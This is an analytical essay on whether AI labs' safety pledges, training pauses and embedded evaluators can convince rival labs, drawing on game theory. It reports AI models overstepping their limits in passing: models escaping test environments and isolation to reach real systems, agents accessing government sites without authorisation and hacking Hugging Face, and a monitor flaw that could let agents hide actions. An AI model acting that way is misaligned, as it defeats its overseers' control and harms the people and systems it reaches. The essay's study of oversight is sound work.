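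The signal works only if A can see that B really took the loss and nobody else offsets it. If k is 1.5 but investors reward the gesture with 1, the net loss is 0.5, which a lab that planned to race would willingly accept.

A large sacrifice is therefore not enough by itself. What counts is whether a less cautious company would have made it too.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage about the delay in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment before training the next generation, and wanted time to reach it. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO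 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the delay if needed.

He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be almost half its lead. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low.

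The two figures measure different things. Anthropic delayed one stage of one model and carried on with the rest of its research, so its staff and computers could do other useful work. It could lose six weeks of sales from the next model but only a few days of progress towards the capabilities that Lifland worries about. The lost sales also matter to a rival judging Anthropic's intentions, because they are part of what Anthropic gave up. But if the delay hardly slows Anthropic's progress, a company bent on racing could accept the same delay.

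Moreover, the lost sales lie in the future, because Anthropic released two new models on 9 November and could sell those while the next one waited. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining MSCI's global indexes, so the rise doesn't show that investors were rewarding Anthropic's caution. Investors had also had more than a month to read about a delay.

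Anthropic disclosed a training delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share offering. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company told investors, in its list of risks, that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. It warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Tech Trenches treats this as the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, and the length and emphasis on security are consistent with that.

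The prospectus matters because a company can face legal action for misleading investors in it. For this reason, Tech Trenches, which is scathing about nearly everything else in Amodei's essay, accepts that Anthropic did change something.

The reported disclosure is weaker evidence of why Anthropic delayed training. It concerns theft, whereas Amodei also gave alignment as a reason. Any developer has a commercial motive to protect its weights, since training a frontier model can cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A company that did not care about safety might therefore still wait a month to keep its best product from being stolen.

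The filing also revealed that four Anthropic models had got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems. Anthropic described responses to this that were separate from the delay, such as suspending some cybersecurity tests. That is consistent with Amodei's statement that no incident caused the delay, but rivals cannot verify the statement.

They also have to take his word for the dates. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date or will see pretraining begin. Archimedes, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the pause on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. That seems right if Anthropic secretly started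 the run in November. A whistleblower seems less likely if the schedule already had some slack and the company presented it as a pause, because there would be no clear lie to expose.

Anthropic had also given investors and the public somewhat different impressions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company as telling investors in its prospectus that it would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise limit the pace of frontier development unless the whole industry did. He thinks it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has reason to sound less self-sacrificing to investors than to the public, so a rival can place most trust in what Anthropic told both, which is that it waited more than a month, partly to secure its weights, and that waiting for safety's sake can make it lose ground to competitors.

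The delay is therefore a real signal, but not a strong one. Suppose a rival started with 50% confidence and thought there was a three-in-four chance that a less cautious Anthropic would have announced the same thing. By the formula above, its confidence should rise to 57%, short of the 67% it needs in the stag hunt.

RogerDearnaley, also commenting under StanislavKrym's post, thought people were paying too much attention to the delay. Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. The reassignment might be the better signal, because it takes the people a racing company would least want to spare. Since the leading labs recruit from one another, rivals also have some chance of hearing whether it happened.

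### Fourteen days after each new model

Amodei also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This received less attention than the six-week delay, but it could matter more. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept to this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the rule would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

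Keeping the rule would also hurt Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz understands the company's core business plan to be using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company in a race would not want to go two weeks without using its best model for that purpose every time it has a new frontier model.

But so far the rule is mostly a promise, and Anthropic calls it an experiment, so it could drop the rule without breaking its word. The rule still lets staff use the new model for alignment, security and safety work during the 14 days. Anthropic decides what qualifies, and a good deal of research could count as either safety or capabilities work. For example, a method for getting a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches complains that the essay names nobody to check the 14 days or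 log which jobs used the new model, though Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge where the line falls. Until someone does, a company that planned to ignore the rule could have announced it just as easily.

Restraint is easier to see when a company withholds a finished model that everyone knows about. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Rivals couldn't confirm the February date, but from April they could see that Anthropic had a model it wasn't selling widely. A company might do that for other reasons, such as lacking the computers to serve the model to everyone. Still, going four months without full revenue from its best product is expensive if the company only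 wants to make a gesture.

### OpenAI's eleven days

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In August it had stopped some training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI had also introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and said it would not pass that cost on to customers.

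The September pause also followed problems with OpenAI's models. The company disclosed at the time that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises OpenAI's further disclosure in November that a research model in training had exploited a flaw in the network settings on 20 September to get round its isolation and gain limited access to the internet.

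OpenAI's pause was much shorter than Anthropic's but stopped more work. OpenAI halted all work on its most capable models for eleven days, whereas Anthropic postponed the start of one training run by six weeks. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Outsiders had some evidence that there was a problem, because the owners of the websites could check their own records, but only OpenAI could confirm when the training stopped and restarted.

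Almost any company in OpenAI's position would have paused. When a model has just got through the barrier meant to contain it, carrying on risks a worse escape, and OpenAI was due at the White House on 29 September to discuss AI safety. Even a company that cared about safety only to avoid lawsuits and angry officials would have wanted to fix the barrier first. An incident makes a pause easier to believe in, but it also makes the pause weaker evidence of the company's caution.

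Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, had made a similar point after earlier pauses, suggesting that next time the companies should act "proactively", before anyone loses control of a model (Fortune, 2026). By that standard, Anthropic's delay is the better signal if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, also during the pause, may be a similar case. The company announced the delay on 28 September because of concerns that its own researchers had raised. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers could see that they didn't have the model, and no accident involving it had forced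 the delay. But the announcement came the day before the White House meeting, when looking careful was unusually valuable.

OpenAI's decision to put off its own share offering raises the same difficulty. Altman told Fortune in September that it would be ill-advised to go public with so much happening on safety, according to TheWrap. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has listed its shares, but they can't tell whether it would have waited anyway for a better price or a calmer market.

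Rivals need not take a costly pause as a sign of good intentions. When OpenAI stopped training in August, Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On that reading, the pause showed that OpenAI had a problem, and gave Anthropic no reason to slow down. Within weeks, Anthropic had also paused some training after incidents of its own.

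OpenAI seems to have been no surer of its rivals. InfoCom reports that in proposals published on 30 November, OpenAI cited its pause as an example of a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. OpenAI was arguing for shared standards, so it had reason to stress the uncertainty. But it had signed the Accord two months earlier, and it evidently did not think it could tell from its rivals' signatures whether their standards were comparable.

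## How rivals and outsiders can see whether a pledge is kept

OpenAI had good reason to be unsure about its rivals, because developers do much of what they have promised out of one another's sight.

| What companies have promised | Who can see whether they do it |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework or a report on what a model can do | Anyone |
| Hire an auditor or set up a board committee | Anyone, if the company announces it |
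| Test models before release | The company and any outside tester; others see only what these two publish |
| Protect model weights | The company, unless a theft becomes public |
| Delay or limit a training run | The company and any evaluators it lets in |
| Use unreleased models carefully | The company and any evaluators it lets in |

Outside testers see more than the public, but the company they test can limit what they pass on. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, with access to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. METR disclosed this in the post, so rivals know that OpenAI could have removed something but can't tell whether it did.

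Once a model is released, competitors can test it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and OpenAI published its findings that August. Tests like these show how a finished model behaves, but not whether its developer did all the testing it had promised or what it is doing with its next model.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

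The most complete check of the 2023 White House pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024, using what the companies had published about themselves.

They turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, based on their original wording. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company got a point for an indicator if its own documents showed that it did what the indicator described, and no point otherwise.

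Wang and colleagues gathered documents up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They disagreed partly because the commitments were vaguely worded. Competitors probably read pledges differently at least as often as these two colleagues did.

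OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic got 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, which may have helped its members. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the pledges suited the business practices of the earliest signatories better.

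The companies averaged 92% on the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Their lowest average was 17%, for model weight security, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points for security, and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats.

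All sixteen companies belonged to a forum for sharing safety information, but the researchers found evidence for only seven that the forum shared information about risks, mostly because those companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. So most of the companies had little evidence to show that they were keeping even the one White House commitment that deals directly with relations among companies.

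### What a rival can infer from silence

A score of zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, requires a company to tell the public what it has done. A company with excellent security for its model weights could have scored 0% on weight security because it published nothing, and it would have had a good reason, since describing the security might help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to meet it. The other companies could therefore probably have said more at little risk.

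How much a rival should infer from a company's silence depends on how often careful companies publish proof. Suppose company A thinks it 60% likely that company B protects its weights well. If half of all well-protected companies publish proof and poorly protected ones can't, B's silence should lower A's estimate to 43% (0.3 out of 0.7). If only one in ten well-protected companies publishes, B's silence should lower it only to 57% (0.54 out of 0.94). When most of an industry is silent, a company that breaks its promise can stay silent too without raising much suspicion.

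If every company kept its pledge but disclosed nothing, the companies would still lack common knowledge that the pledges were being kept. Suppose A hires an engineer from B and learns that B tests its models thoroughly, but B doesn't know that A has learned this. B may still think that A will race because it expects B to cut corners. In the stag hunt, B would then have a reason to race too, even though it has been careful and A knows it. If B published evidence that A could check, B would also know what A had seen.

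A company's claim to have kept a promise isn't enough to show that it did. Salesforce said its programme of rewards for finding security flaws fulfilled one commitment, but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues thought the commitment required more than public disclosure. They preferred Anthropic's approach of listing on a web page what it has done to meet each commitment, which at least lets rivals see what Anthropic thinks it promised.

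### Tracking the newer pledges

For the Seoul commitments, the simplest check is whether a company has published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Even this check has borderline cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, so the number of missing frameworks is six or eight depending on whether those documents count.

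METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks quotes each company on the same subjects, such as thresholds and oversight. METR doesn't grade the frameworks or check whether the companies follow them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for stronger action on extreme risks from AI, grades AI companies on safety. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

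Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also sent the companies a survey about matters they seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protection. Five of the nine answered. Alibaba and the three companies that failed did not, so it is again hard to tell whether they have poor practices or simply did not report what they do.

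These checks can rate the same company differently, mostly because they measure different things. OpenAI finished ahead of Anthropic on Wang and colleagues' count of disclosures but behind it in the experts' overall judgement. METR notes that xAI's framework relies on numerical benchmarks more than most do, which should make its thresholds easier to check. But the index's reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so a rival could learn that xAI had crossed a threshold without knowing what xAI would do next.

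Whether a company has kept its pledge to reward people for reporting flaws depends on the standard used to judge it. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published by the newsletter Transformer, independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that after a year most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, though often weakly. He said that even a reward scheme that left out many problems with models arguably complied. Wang and colleagues gave one point for having a scheme and another for including AI systems in it, so a company that Stein-Perlman would pass could get only one of the two points.

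Companies also dispute the grades. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. Several reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger AI regulation, which gives a company with a low grade another reason to dismiss it.

A determined competitor could find most of this information without help, but an index lets all the developers see the same grade and know that the others have seen it. However, the grades are based mainly on documents, and the index's reviewers concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to safety practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

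### When rivals see different evidence

Game theorists distinguish between public monitoring, where all parties see the same evidence of conduct, and private monitoring, where each sees its own. A published grade is public evidence, even if it is sometimes wrong, while information a company hears about a rival from a new recruit or a shared supplier is private.

The difference matters most when restraint depends on a threat, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between developers. Suppose labs A and B each plan to be careful until they see evidence that the other has raced, and to race from then on. Suppose also that this evidence is wrong 10% of the time.

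If the evidence that lab B raced is a public report, lab A knows that B has read it too and now expects A to race. B will therefore race, so A is better off racing too, even if it suspects the report is wrong. Each lab can see that the other would carry out its threat to race, which gives both a reason to be careful in the first place.

Now suppose each lab has only private evidence, and A sees signs that B has raced. A had expected B to be careful, so the most likely explanation is a false alarm. If A has been careful too, there is also a 90% chance that B's evidence about A looks fine and that B plans to carry on as before. If A raced in response, it would probably wreck a working arrangement, so it ignores the signs. B can predict this and conclude that it could cut a test short without provoking A.

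Michihiro Kandori's 2002 survey, *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, explains that cooperation is harder to sustain when each party has to guess what the others have seen. Theorists have found more complicated strategies that still work, and letting the parties publicly announce what they have observed often helps.

In *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (2002), George Mailath and Stephen Morris studied an intermediate case where everyone sees nearly the same evidence, as when companies read the same report but occasionally interpret it differently. Mailath and Morris found that a plan to race forever after one bad report often breaks down even if such differences are very rare. A plan that depends only on a fixed number of recent reports can survive if the parties strictly prefer to follow it and their evidence is similar enough.

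AI developers would do better to judge one another on recent, regular reports about definite questions than on a long list of old suspicions, because misreadings accumulate. If each of two labs misreads 1% of reports, the chance that at least one of them has misread one of the last two reports is about 4%. Over the last forty reports, or ten years of quarterly reporting, the chance is about 55%, so neither lab could be confident that they both remembered the same history.

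### Reports that reach only the board

The 2026 Accord does little to provide such reports. The auditors due by the end of December will report to each company's own directors, and the Accord doesn't require companies to show the findings to the other signatories. Even if all six audits were excellent, each board would learn only about its own company.

An informed board can still make a company keep its word. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety and security committee, testified at a trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, welcomed this but noted that little had emerged about when or why the committee used its powers. The delays may have made the models safer, but they could not have given OpenAI's rivals a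 reason to trust it until the rivals learned about them from the testimony.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could turn private evidence into public evidence, provided that the company lets them publish.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluator that Anthropic is developing:

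| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic can't veto what METR says about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove only material that falls in narrow categories set in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so without revealing the removed content.

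These terms inform competitors fairly well. OpenAI and Google will be able to read the same report, and both will know that Anthropic could not have blocked an unwelcome conclusion. They can also learn from METR's judgement without seeing all the evidence behind it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence that readers couldn't see.

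METR also works inside OpenAI, but it can't privately tell each company how the other is behaving. Clubic reports that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the work of METR's embedded team. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from other METR staff. These rules protect trade secrets, and companies might not let METR in without them. They also mean that one company can learn about another through METR only from what METR publishes.

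Competitors may put less trust in favorable findings from Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, because Accenture might lose a valuable partner by publishing unfavorable ones. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own requirements say that evaluators should not be financially dependent, according to Clubic.

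### OpenAI's assessors

In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
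- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses late in training. It can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
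- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A rival would then know that something was missing but would have to guess what.

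Assessors can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams in many cases. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms Mowshowitz quotes support much of the magazine's criticism.

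ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the 2026 Accord. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, but that the assessments fall well short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI can therefore be right that it is keeping one pledge while critics are right that it has gone back on another.

None of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, although Mowshowitz regards checking this as the main job of an embedded evaluator. This is a serious gap for rivals, because Apollo may find that one model doesn't deceive its developers, but rivals also need to know whether OpenAI will delay the next model if Apollo finds that that one does.

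The terms of outside reviews may improve with practice. In a pilot that ended on 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary, and that the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions improves on those terms.

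METR's Frontier Risk Report comes closer to what rivals need. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models and review confidential evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. All four could read METR's general conclusions, but each learned the details only about itself.

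### Models that stay inside the company

Models that a developer keeps for its own use are the hardest to observe. A promise to test models before release doesn't apply to a model that the developer never releases. Outsiders can't buy access to such a model and may not know that it exists. A developer that has stopped work can look the same from outside as one that is secretly using its best model to build the next, because neither is releasing anything.

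This makes some of the most important pledges the least visible. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research covers only internal use. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. Apollo's second report will cover internal use at OpenAI, but only during a four-month pilot.

Even evaluators with good access may miss a great deal. Mother Jones reports that METR and Redwood researchers had six days on site to investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. They had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An evaluator's report that mentions no breach is therefore weaker evidence that a pledge was kept than it might seem, especially if the evaluator had little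 time.

### Verifying a training run

Technical verification could reduce this reliance on people. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are working on. The developer would record each training run, and an inspector would rerun small parts of it to check that the recorded steps lead from one snapshot to the next. A snapshot that matched no declared run would reveal a secret one.

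By 2025 researchers had worked out many more options, but few were ready to use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent layers of verification, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against cheating. In their July 2026 statement, the industry employees were still asking for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

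Verification of this kind works best for questions about computing power. It could have shown that Anthropic did not start a large training run in November, but not that Anthropic had ever planned to start one. A record of chip use also cannot show whether a safety test was any good, so developers would still need evaluators whom their rivals trusted.

### When seeing more speeds up the race

More openness can also be dangerous. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams usually become less careful when they learn about one another's capabilities, while knowing how cautious the others are has no effect on how careful they are.

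Developers already publish information about their models' capabilities, the more dangerous kind, more readily than information about safety tests. All sixteen companies in Wang and colleagues' study reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests that covered every risk area named in the White House commitment. Competitors could therefore see one another's progress more easily than the precautions each was taking.

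An evaluator can report on a company's caution without revealing much about its model's capability, for example by confirming that the company finished its planned tests and waited 14 days. But if a company holds back a model that has crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons, it can't prove that it kept its promise without revealing that it has such a model. A rival might respond by stopping too, or by trying to catch up while the company waits.

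Evidence about a rival's conduct can also do harm. Suppose A is 80% sure that B will be careful. In the stag hunt, A would then be careful too, but it would race if a reliable audit showed that B was racing. If A is only 50% sure, it races without an audit, and an audit showing that B was careful would lead A to be careful as well. Audits are therefore most useful where trust is low. OpenAI's complaint that it could not tell whether other labs applied comparable standards suggests that trust among the leading developers is low enough for published audits of conduct to do more good than harm. The case for publishing more about capabilities is much weaker, at least if the aim is to reduce racing.

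## How a broken pledge is punished

Suppose a published audit shows that lab B skipped the safety tests it had promised to run. In the stag hunt, B has hurt itself, because it would have done better by being careful alongside lab A. In the prisoner's dilemma, B has gained, and it will do the same again unless it expects to be punished later. Rivals, employees, customers and courts could all punish it.

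### The threat to race

In the labs' prisoner's dilemma, each lab gets 4 if both are careful and 2 if both race, while a lab that races alone gets 5. If they play only once, both race. If they play repeatedly, lab A can be careful until it detects a breach and race from then on. Lab B then gains 1 by breaking its pledge (5 instead of 4), but if A finds out, B loses 2 in every later period (2 instead of 4).

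How much those later losses matter to B depends on δ, the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. When δ is 0.9, a loss of 2 counts as 1.8 today if it comes in the next period, 1.62 if it comes in the period after that, and so on. Together the losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), or 18. If A detects a breach with probability q, B expects to lose 18q, so it keeps its pledge if q is at least 1/18, or about 0.06.

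With R for the payoff from joint restraint, P for joint speed and T for being fast alone, restraint holds when

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

| δ | Value today of losing 2 in every later period | Lowest q that deters a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.00 |

If δ is below 1/3, even certain detection is not enough to deter B from cheating. The thresholds are the same if B plans to keep cheating until A catches it, because B faces the same choice each period.

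The first row is encouraging, since patient labs need to catch only about one breach in eighteen. But the formula assumes that A never mistakes careful conduct for a breach. If A sometimes does, a single mistake could start a permanent race, so the labs may prefer to race for a few periods and then return to careful conduct. A shorter race is a weaker punishment, so the labs need to be much better at detecting breaches. At δ = 0.9, B loses 4.9 from a three-period race instead of 18 from a permanent one, so q has to be at least 0.21. With a one-period race, q has to be at least 0.56.

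Racing is also an odd punishment because it harms A as much as B, along with anyone whom a less careful industry puts at risk. If one of the Accord's six signatories cheated, the other five would have to abandon their own precautions to punish it. B may suspect that they would rather forgive a violation, and then the threat won't deter B.

### When somebody can win

The weight δ reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next period. Suppose δ would be 0.9 if the labs were sure to go on competing, but each period there is a 20% chance that one of them gets far enough ahead to end the contest. Then δ falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and q has to be at least 0.19. If the chance is 50%, q has to be at least 0.61. At 65%, δ is below 1/3 and no amount of monitoring is enough.

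The possibility of a decisive win would also make cheating more tempting. If the winner gets a prize worth 1,000 and one breach raises B's chance of winning by two percentage points, that increase alone is worth 20 to B. B stands to lose only 18 at δ = 0.9, so it would cheat even if it were certain to get caught.

The threat of a race is therefore weakest when a developer thinks it is close to a decisive lead, which is also when many people would most want it to be careful. Cooperation depends partly on the labs not knowing exactly which release will settle the contest. If they knew, nothing could deter cheating on that release, so neither lab would have a reason to hold back on the one before it, and so on back to the first.

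Faster reporting helps deter cheating because rivals find out and respond sooner. A lab that cheats for two weeks before the others react gains less than one that cheats for a year.

### Punishing only those who pledged

A penalty that slowed down only the developer who broke the pledge would be better than having every developer race. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties of this kind. In its main example, two developers compete for a prize of 10,000, which takes about 100 rounds of work to win at normal speed. Safe development costs 1 a round. Unsafe development costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast, but it may cause a disaster that wipes out everything the unsafe developer has earned.

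Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but they keep their winnings only if they avoid a disaster. If the risk of disaster is below 1/3, they do better on average when both are unsafe. If the risk is above about 0.78, they tend to choose safety without outside pressure. Between those two levels, they would do better if both were safe, but they tend to end up unsafe.

Before they start, the developers can pledge to be safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. Each follows one of five strategies:

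| Strategy | Willing to pledge? | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AS-in | Yes | Safe if the other developer pledges too, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| AS-out | No | Always safe |
| AU-in | Yes | Always unsafe, so it breaks its pledge |
| AU-out | No | Always unsafe |
| PS | Yes | Like AS-in, but punishes a partner that breaks the pledge |

A developer that punishes its partner slows the partner down and loses some of its own speed. In another version of the model, an outside institution does the punishing, so the PS strategy isn't needed. In a simulated population of 100, developers tend to copy higher-earning strategies and occasionally try one at random.

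AU-out is the most common strategy when the risk is low, PS when it is intermediate, and AS-out when it is high. Pledges make the most difference to safety at the lower end of the intermediate range, especially when punishing slows the punisher only a little. When it slows the punisher as much as the cheater, some AU-in cheaters survive.

Han and colleagues compared this with punishing all unsafe conduct, whether or not the developer had pledged. If punishment hurts the punished developer a lot and the punisher only a little, developers act safely even when the risk is so low that they would do better by being fast. If it hurts the punisher a lot, much unsafe conduct remains at intermediate risk. Punishing only pledge-breakers reduces both problems. Developers can openly refuse to pledge when the risk is low, and at intermediate risk refusing doesn't give them an advantage over PS developers,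 who act unsafely towards anyone who won't pledge. An outside institution that punishes only pledge-breakers gets similar results.

These results depend on the model counting only the harm a disaster does to the developer responsible. If it also counted harm to others, speed would be worth the risk in fewer cases, and letting developers avoid punishment by refusing to pledge would look less attractive.

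The model also makes pledges binding once a developer chooses to make one. The journal version of the paper acknowledges that binding commitments backed by sanctions are closer to law than to ordinary soft law. In the main example, a strong sanction cuts a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. No AI company can slow a rival this way, so the finding supports adding penalties to pledges more than the pledges companies have made so far. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheater's public reputation could serve as the punishment.

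### Three disputed breaches

The 2023 White House commitments appointed nobody to rule on complaints, so critics had to make their case in public. A year later, Transformer reported that OpenAI's bug bounty program excluded problems with its models, although the commitments covered them. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-replication.

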